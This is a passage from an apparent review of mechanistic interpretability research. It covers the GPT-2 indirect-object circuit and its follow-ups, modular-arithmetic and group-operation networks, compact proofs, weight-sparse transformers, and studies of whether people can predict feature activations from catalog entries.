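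They confirmed it by comparing attention weights. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8, counting from zero) attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gave "John" more than twice as much weight as "Mary". Two other S-inhibition heads strongly favored "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually gets these sentences right.

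To describe the full model, they repeated the original path patching on the new sentences. The same 26 heads mattered. The original circuit had 110 edges, and it needed only 10 more for the second "Mary" and another 10 for a third. The enlarged circuits reached about 77 percent of the model's logit difference. They also found a previous-token head, 2.2, that attended mainly to whichever name came first. Both the model and the enlarged circuit did better when that name was Mary.

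The list of heads held up better than the written algorithm or the exact wiring. Nainani and colleagues used the diagram to decide where to look, but they needed new experiments to find which connections it lacked and why the isolated circuit had seemed to perform so well. Their study compares the circuit with the model and does not measure whether the diagram helps people predict the model's behavior. Someone who had never seen the diagram might also have guessed that repeating the name Mary would make the model perform worse.

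### Repairing a different task in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used the indirect-object circuit to find out why GPT-2 medium was failing at a different task, Colored Objects. A prompt in this task might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's color. The model always answered with one of the three colors but chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time.

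They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small was too weak at the task. They couldn't reuse the original list of heads, since layer 9, head 9 of one model has nothing to do with layer 9, head 9 of another. They could still use the classes of heads and the method for finding them, and when they repeated the path patching on the indirect-object task, they found the same classes in the larger model. But the negative head didn't do the harm that a reader relying on its label would have expected. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads lower the score of the right name, whereas the one in GPT-2 medium attended to the second mention of the subject and lowered the score of the wrong name. By their measure, it was the most important head of all.

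Merullo and colleagues then traced the Colored Objects task in the same way. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78 percent) also belonged to the indirect-object circuit. By contrast, a circuit for choosing a later year than a given one shared only 3 of its 18 components with the indirect-object circuit. In the color task, duplicate-token and induction heads again detected a repeated word, here "pencil", and mover heads copied the answer. But different heads guided the movers, directing their attention toward the right answer instead of away from wrong ones. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colors, including the right one.

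At the last position of each prompt, the researchers therefore forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to split their attention between the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent, and the model made no new mistakes.

This edit couldn't be used to fix the model in practice, because pointing the heads at the wrong answers requires knowing the right one. Part of the gain is also unsurprising. The negative head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so aiming it at wrong answers is bound to help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1 percent. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 percent, which is better evidence for the circuit because these heads work mainly through the movers. The movers then attended less to the wrong colors, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the original diagram.

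None of the three researchers had worked on the original paper, yet they diagnosed a fault in a model it had barely examined and predicted the effects of an intervention. They did more than Naur's group B managed without advice. But they did it by repeating the original analysis twice, using the first paper as a guide to what they might find. They took over mainly the producers' method.

### What the negative heads do

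The original diagram showed the negative heads working against the right answer, which was a puzzle. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text instead of sentences about John and Mary. They concluded that it mainly stops the model from repeating words too readily. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

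In the indirect-object task, the name movers raise the score of "Mary", and the "negative name mover" head lowers it, as it would for any predicted word already in the sentence. The head's label accurately described its behavior on 15 templates but was a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

McDougall and colleagues checked their account of the head against the model's weights and found that, for 84.7 percent of the words in the vocabulary, attending to a word made it one of the ten that the head suppressed most. To check the account against the model's behavior, they ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, which preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. They could not say exactly when or how strongly the head would act in a given text.

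Their account also explains part of the compensation that surprised Wang and colleagues. Removing the name movers makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. By their measure, the two negative heads account for 39 percent of the compensation. The backup heads work by a different mechanism.

This is the least clear case of a reader learning from an artifact, because Arthur Conmy was an author of both papers. The diagram gave the head's location and an observation that needed explaining. The explanation came from studying texts that the first paper had not used.

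### How faithfulness depends on the ablation

The 87 percent figure depends on several choices that the producers could reasonably have made differently. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied these choices without changing the circuit.

One choice is whether to ablate heads or the connections between components, called edges. Ablating a head changes its input to every later component, while ablating an edge changes its input to only one. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges and distinguished word positions as the diagram does, the median score was well over 100 percent, even though this test matches the original hypothesis most closely. Scores fell when they ablated at every position or used activations from a single other sentence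 instead of an average. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for each, and a faithfulness of 100 percent. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first, and found that scores for individual sentences varied widely. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many single sentences, so its faithfulness is a poor guide to how well a reader could predict the model's output on any one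 of them.

Better technique would not remove all of this variation, because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. In one of them, an edge carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every text of a given length. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information and breaks the program, but replacing its activity with activity from another text of that length changes nothing. So whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation, even when the program is known. In the indirect-object task, zero ablation tests for a circuit that works out that a name should come next and also chooses the name. Replacing activity with its average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice between names.

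A reader therefore needs to know both what a diagram shows and how its producers tested it. Wang and colleagues described their ablation, so this knowledge was not tacit, but it took a separate study to show its consequences, as it did with S2 hacking. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of this kind and found that no two had used the same ablation method.

### Other subgraphs that give the right name

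Researchers had already found several explanations for a single behavior in toy networks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for several explanations of one behavior in GPT-2. They trained a search program to find a small set of edges that could do the indirect-object task with every other edge set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Both produced the right name every time. Across 20 runs, only 11 edges appeared in every set.

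From those 11 edges they extracted a subgraph of three that still chose the right name 86.7 percent of the time. Its edges lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which makes the right name less likely in the full model. The subgraph probably works by counting names. It has no edge that could direct the head's attention, so the head presumably attends to all the words about equally and suppresses the name John, which appears twice, more than Mary, which appears once. If so, the subgraph could not choose between two names that each appear twice, whereas the full model usually can. A subgraph may therefore be fairly accurate on the original sentences and still misrepresent how the model solves them.

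Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is only one of many valid mechanisms. They argue that the alternatives are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. Their results clearly show that many subgraphs are sufficient for the task when everything else is set to zero, but it is less clear that the intact model relies on each of them. Their accuracy measure is also lenient, since it requires only that the right name score higher than the wrong one. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4 percent of their edges when the circuits had to give the right answer, but 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Stricter requirements leave fewer alternatives, though in this experiment they still left several.

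Researchers now use the original diagram to check the output of programs that search for circuits. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present a software library, CircuitKIT, and compare six such programs on this task. They counted how many of 15 heads from the original circuit appeared among each program's 15 top-ranked components, and measured faithfulness both by patching and by zero ablation.

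| Program | Original heads found (of 15) | Patching score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The first three programs use the model's gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and they recovered most of the 15 heads that people had found by hand. EAP-GP found the most heads but had the second-lowest ablation score. CD-T, which tracks how much each component contributes to the answer, found none of them and had the highest ablation score. Seth and colleagues ran each program with a single random seed and did not intend to rank them. They also note that having to return a fixed number of components put ACDC at a disadvantage.

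CD-T scored zero partly because 12 of its 15 top components were MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues had deliberately left out of their investigation. Anyone who evaluates other methods against their diagram without knowing this will mistake a gap in the original study for an error in the new one.

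## Small networks whose algorithm was written out in full

Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks out of their GPT-2 diagram and could test it on only a sample of sentences. With a small network trained on one mathematical task, researchers can account for every layer and run the network on every possible input. They also know the mathematics of the task in advance. If a written description can convey the theory of any network to someone who hasn't studied it, it should be able to do so for one of these.

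### Adding numbers on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The training set contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized those pairs and only much later began to answer the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

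The trained network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The attention heads and the MLP block combine two numbers by the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

and the final weights give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

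which is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

The same method works for adding hours on a clock face, modulo 12. Take 10 + 3. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. By the angle-addition identities, the sum of the two angles has cosine 0.87 and sine 0.5, which is the point at 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

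The right answer, 1, scores only slightly higher than its neighbors 0 and 2, which both score 0.87. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap. If a second set of angles uses steps of 150 degrees instead of 30, the total for 1 rises to 2, while the best wrong answers, 3 and 11, reach only 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies.

The formula with these five frequencies accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with the formula cut the loss by 80 percent. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly hurt performance, whereas removing all the others improved it. The researchers also tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the circuit formed well before accuracy on new pairs jumped, but they could not predict when the jump would come.

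### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and found that many do not use the clock method. When they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight, the network still put the numbers on a circle, but it worked with the midpoint between them.

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the center at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. The midpoint of 0 and 1, which also add up to 1, lies on the same line but farther out. Every sum has its own line, and the network finds the one nearest to the midpoint, as if deciding which slice of a pizza it fell in. The method fails for numbers opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the circle, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The score for answer c is

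|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

or the clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the numbers move apart.

A reader who knew only the clock would wrongly expect the network to be equally confident about near and distant pairs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the equal-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its logits, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. With a single circle, the network got 32.8 percent of the sums right, because of the pairs that sit opposite each other on the circle. With three circles it reached 91.4 percent, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

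Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention across many networks. Those with circular representations tended to use the clock algorithm when attention was strong and the pizza algorithm when it was weak. But only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task met their strict standard for circularity, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 percent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyze in detail. Readers of a complete account of one network therefore learned what to measure in another, but little about which algorithm it would use, even for the same sums.

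Other researchers have made good use of the clock account. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) used the formula to separate the trigonometric part of a network's logits from the rest. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied Nanda and colleagues' analysis to an image-generating network and found the same identities. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) built the circle into the architecture, expecting the network to skip the long memorization phase. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) assumed the trigonometric algorithm without checking, because its transformer had attention. Zhong and colleagues' results make that assumption reasonable but not safe.

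Multiplication modulo a prime shows how a reader can know the published account of an algorithm and still miss another case of it. Earlier researchers had looked for the same few waves in networks that multiply, found a mix of all frequencies, and concluded that multiplication needed a different, less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mix to the order in which they had arranged the numbers. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and 2, which gives 5, or 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, multiplication becomes addition and the clock reappears. Naur thought no document could supply this kind of recognition. Someone working from the published account did eventually make the connection, but the account hadn't made it obvious.

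### Two accounts of the same network

Addition modulo 113 is one example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, in which every combination can be undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine such shuffles, and proposed an algorithm for any finite group:

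1. Turn each of the two inputs into a matrix.
2. Multiply the matrices.
3. For each candidate answer, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total (the *trace*) is largest for the right answer.

The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, traces from two families of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the logits, and removing the components the algorithm relied on destroyed performance. Other networks used other families, so they concluded that the general method recurs across networks but the particular circuits are arbitrary.

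*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated this setup but found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case with one-by-one matrices. Instead, nearly every neuron responded to sets of shuffles called *cosets*, such as the 24 shuffles that move card 1 to position 5.

One of these neurons can detect whether two shuffles together take the card in position 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some position, and the second moves the card in some position to position 5. The original card reaches position 5 only if those two positions are the same. The neuron gives the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracts one shuffle's value from the other's, so the result is zero exactly when the positions match. The network uses many such neurons to rule out wrong answers.

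Stander and colleagues tested this by changing how the hidden neurons respond. A hidden neuron outputs zero when its total is negative, so it misses half of the mismatches. When the researchers made the neurons output the absolute value of the total instead, accuracy stayed at 100 percent and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. They could also explain why the traces had fitted the logits so well, since the number of cosets that two shuffles share correlates with the traces. The two groups disagreed even though Stander and colleagues thanked Chughtai for discussions throughout the project.

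Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined both accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that both described individual neurons correctly but neither explained how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the step that multiplies the matrices as a black box. Stander and colleagues had not said which of many possible sets of weights the network uses, and some of those sets would work badly. In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, and the network has a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set.

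Their account also explained why, in the first group's data, networks learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The family learned more often needs only 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and got results in the same direction. Such interventions can refute an account of a network's algorithm, but results that fit the account are only weak evidence for it.

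### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. A *compact proof* takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a number that its accuracy cannot fall below. It works in four steps:

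1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find how far the idealized network is sure to score the right answer above every wrong one.
3. Find the most by which the real network could reduce this lead.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get these right.

If the idealized network favors the right answer by 5 and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network still gives the right answer. If the lead could shrink by 6, the input doesn't count toward the guarantee, even if the real network gets it right. A false explanation can only lower the guarantee, because it produces an idealized network so far from the real one that the possible reduction computed in step 3 is as large as the lead.

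The explanation also has to save computation. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealized network treats all inputs alike, so running it once is enough for step 2 on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. They trained 100 networks and tried three ways of bounding their accuracy. Running every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the exact accuracy, 100 percent. The proof based on their own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4 percent on average. The coset account guaranteed 0 percent for every network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

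The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent because it was near 100 percent for about half of the networks and 0 for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with a guarantee of 0 departed from their account, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. On the 55 networks without such departures, the guarantee averaged 91.7 percent. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier groups had observed, so no one could have told from those properties alone that half of the networks worked differently.

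A guarantee of 0 doesn't show that an explanation is false, because the guarantee also depends on how someone translates the explanation into a program. Wherever the explanation leaves something unspecified, the program must use the worst case. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary about cosets. The method is also harder to apply to larger networks because of what *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* calls "structureless errors", small deviations that have no pattern to exploit and accumulate from one step to the next.

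A compact proof tests a written explanation without requiring a reader to predict anything. But writing the proof requires close reading, because the programmer cannot skip over anything the explanation leaves out. While writing such a proof, Wu and colleagues learned that their own explanation was incomplete.

In this dispute, two groups had every weight, every possible input and a well-developed branch of mathematics to draw on, yet they described different algorithms. If the complete weights leave this much open in a network with one hidden layer, a diagram of selected parts of a large model will leave more open. A third group used both published accounts to arrive at a better theory. This is some support for Knuth's view that documents can carry a theory, and some evidence against Naur's view that they cannot revive one, though the group's members were already experts in this kind of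 analysis.

### Explanations that pass the same tests

Wu and colleagues could reconcile the two accounts because each was partly right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests would single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A person could compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same answers but use different intermediate values.

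Researchers usually look for such an algorithm in one of two ways. They either find a circuit that reproduces the behavior and then interpret its parts, or start from a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. In the second case, they test the match by patching. Changing those neurons' activations should alter the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding value alters the algorithm's answer.

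Neither approach gave a unique result. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly, and a single circuit allowed several consistent interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues started from candidate algorithms instead, they tried only two, and the same network passed the patching test perfectly for both, each in more than one set of neurons. These explanations are incompatible because they differ on what the network computes, or where, at the same level of detail.

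XOR has only four possible inputs, so it rules out fewer explanations than a richer task would. But the nearly separate subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 suggest that the problem persists in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues point out that one could drop the demand for a unique explanation and require only that an explanation support prediction and control. All of the rival explanations would then be acceptable for the inputs and interventions already tested. But readers also want to understand untested cases, where two explanations with perfect scores may lead to different predictions or interventions.

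### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also train a network so that a circuit diagram describes it better. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others.

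They then chose 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average over the training text, which is a stricter test than using averages over similar sentences, as Wang and colleagues did. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* models that predicted code equally well.

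One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or channel and an edge is a single weight. Its attention head matches the query against a *key* at each position and copies a *value* from the positions that match. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
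2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the mark's type.
3. A positive copy leads the model to output a double mark, and a negative copy a single one.

That is the whole mechanism for this task, but the circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that the two neurons and the head's key and value channels have to the rest of the network. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

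Another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a failure. To close a list in Python, the model must output two closing brackets if the list is inside another one. One head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, against 0.1 for one. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as unnested. The researchers found that the full model did fail on longer lists in this way. They also used the circuit to induce errors by placing unmatched opening brackets earlier in the text.

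This prediction succeeded, but the people who made it had also made the diagram. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same averaging method, or long lists may be harder, which someone without a diagram might have guessed. The circuits were also favorable examples, since the researchers chose three that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand.

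OpenAI released the models, the circuits and code for displaying them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used the coding model to test explanations of single weights, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This work used the network, but it does not show that anyone else has worked from the circuit diagrams. The models are of little practical interest to outsiders. Gao and colleagues describe them as extremely inefficient to train and run and unlikely ever to match the best dense models. They have early results on linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that the readable sparse model can stand in for the dense one.

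### Complete or merely useful explanations

Leo Gao defends the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares it to using a debugger instead of print statements, which give a few clues at a time and can mislead. A debugger exposes wrong assumptions that the programmer did not know about. He also expects people who know why a method works to be better able to predict when it will fail. As a sign of progress, he contrasts the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit with sparse circuits of about six neurons and attention channels. He admits that the comparison is awkward because his team trained new models to be readable. He also admits that neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

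Neel Nanda, who helped discover the clock algorithm, favors a pragmatic approach that judges interpretability by how well it helps with particular problems, without waiting for a complete account. A commenter on Gao's post argues that a complete account may be impossible because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail, and no person can hold all of it. According to the commenter, even a full answer to one narrow question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network, and backup and negative heads, like those in GPT-2, make even approximate answers less reliable than one might hope.

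The results from small networks support both sides. More complete accounts did better there, since Wu and colleagues' explanation provided guarantees that the partial ones could not and also solved a puzzle. But it covered only about half of the networks, and each network had one hidden layer and performed a task that mathematicians fully understand.

The two positions suggest different experiments with readers. If incomplete diagrams hold readers back, people new to the model should predict its failure on long lists more often when given the bracket circuit than when given only the model, and they should do worse when parts of the diagram are missing. On the pragmatic view, a cruder diagram would be just as good if it helped them as much.

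## Predicting when a feature fires from its catalog entry

In the simplest prediction test, a reader studies one feature's catalog entry, then says whether the feature will fire on a new text. A reader who fails is unlikely to be able to use the feature to predict or change anything else. Even a reader who passes may not understand the model, because the feature may have little to do with the model's answer. The first experiments of this kind tested people on image networks.

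### People and image units

Before SAEs, researchers who studied image classifiers usually treated the network's own filters, or *units*, as features. A unit activates strongly when an image contains a particular kind of content, such as stripes or dogs' ears. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit of the classifier GoogLeNet and nine at the opposite extreme. The participants then predicted which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly.

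The reference images were photographs in one condition and synthetic images in another. A program had optimized the synthetic images to activate the unit as strongly as possible, and researchers often published such images to show what a unit detects. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline, but people did better with them in both experiments. The ten people in the first experiment chose correctly in 92 percent of trials with photographs, 82 percent with synthetic images, and close to 50 percent, the chance level, without reference images. In the second experiment, 23 people chose correctly in 91 percent of trials with photographs and 72 percent with synthetic images.

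The second experiment also compared lay people with participants who already knew this kind of network and found no significant difference. It had too few participants to rule out a modest difference, but matching pictures evidently doesn't take much training in interpretability.

Both new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same design on 767 units from nine image networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. They did no better on any other network than on GoogLeNet, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters and some had trained on 400 times as many images.

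For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by picking new photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. They kept the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that people had read well in the easy test were not necessarily readable in the harder one. People had learned from the strongest examples what activates a unit most, but much less about how it behaves the rest of the time. An SAE catalog entry also shows mainly the strongest examples.

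Some of the 80 percent does not come from understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People still chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32. They could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references without knowing what the unit detects. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 80 percent. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, putting ViT-B/32 ahead by about 26 points to 23.

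Colin and colleagues therefore designed a test without answer choices, so participants could not eliminate a wrong one, and used SAE features instead of units. Participants studied a feature's reference images, then saw a new image and clicked where they thought the feature fired. The score depends on how the activation at that spot ranks among all the pixels, and a spot of average activation scores 0.5. For example, if the average activation exceeds that of 80 percent of the pixels and the activation at the clicked spot exceeds that of 95 percent, the spot is three quarters of the way from 80 to 100, and the click scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

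In another version, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered 377 people and six networks. The median score for click accuracy was 86 out of 100 for a network trained on labeled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of similar size. People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, but their clicks were least accurate for that network and their descriptions agreed least with one another. A reader's confidence that they understand an entry is therefore poor evidence that they do.

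### From a feature to the model's answer

Someone who can predict a unit's activation may still be unable to predict the model's answer. Older experiments tested how well people predict answers, mostly with explanations other than features and circuits, such as lists of the words that most influenced a classifier. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a classifier's output before and after they saw explanations. They tested five kinds of explanation and found clear benefits in very few cases. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

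In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 participants and models that estimated apartment prices. People predicted a model's estimates better when they could see its formula and it had few terms. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Information that helps people predict a model's outputs can therefore make them worse at a related task.

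Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, had people edit hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident about whether each review was genuine or fake. When the classifier added up a weight for each word, people who had studied the weights did better than a control group without explanations. When the classifier was BERT, an early transformer, common explanations of its individual decisions gave people no such advantage. The control group matters because people can often guess what a classifier will do from their own knowledge of hotel reviews.

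Searches of arXiv and the web found no scored study in which outsiders used features or circuits to predict a language model's output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people on prediction, but gives them the model's own verbal explanations. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), five doctoral students who already knew about sparse autoencoders spent half an hour with a catalog of 6,144 features from a model that sorts news articles into four topics. They looked for features that went with particular topics or mistakes, but nobody scored their predictions on new articles.

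The students complained that catalog entries showed only a few words around the token where a feature fired most strongly, and they wanted to read whole articles. A feature can depend on words outside that snippet, so if a user copied the snippet into the tool's test box, the feature might respond differently than it did in the entry. Some students also found features they couldn't interpret at all, and suspected the SAE was at fault.

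*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports the closest experiment to Borowski and colleagues' for a language model. People saw five short passages and had to find the *intruder*. The feature fired on the other four, which had the relevant tokens highlighted, while the intruder had random tokens highlighted. Across 56 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, people found the intruder 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When the four examples came from the top of the feature's activation range, they found it 78 percent of the time. Accuracy was above 80 percent for a third of the features and below 30 percent for one in seven.

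People can learn to recognize many language-model features from a handful of examples, without a label. But the people who did this were Paulo and Belrose, who had trained the SAEs. They almost certainly didn't know thousands of features individually, but they knew what kinds of pattern SAEs tend to find. It is still unknown how well someone without that knowledge would do.

### How labels get their scores

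Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Doing the same for a catalog with millions of entries would be too expensive, so researchers use language models to test the labels as well as to write them.

In *simulation*, the second model reads the label and a text, and estimates how strongly the feature fires on each token. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes the usual score as the correlation between these estimates and the true activations. Take a feature labeled "names of fruit" and the text "She ate a ripe mango":

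| Token | She | ate | a | ripe | mango |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Estimate from the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Both rows average 2. To find the correlation, one subtracts this average from every number, multiplies the two differences for each token and adds up the products, which gives 60. The squared differences add up to 48 for one row and 80 for the other. Dividing 60 by the square root of 48 × 80, which is about 62, gives a correlation of 0.97. The label scores almost perfectly although it misses "ripe". An estimate of 1 for "mango" instead of 10 would get the same score, because correlation ignores scale.

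Simulation requires a capable model and a separate estimate for every token, so researchers often use tests that take less compute. In *detection*, the model only predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a text. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the feature fires on a highlighted token.

These scores depend heavily on which texts the test uses. Suppose the feature labeled "names of fruit" fires only on citrus. A detection test might use five texts on which it fires, all about lemons and oranges, and five random texts about other things. A reader who trusts the label gets all ten right. Given a hundred new texts about fruit, of which 30 mention citrus, the same reader would predict that the feature fires on all of them and would be wrong about 70.

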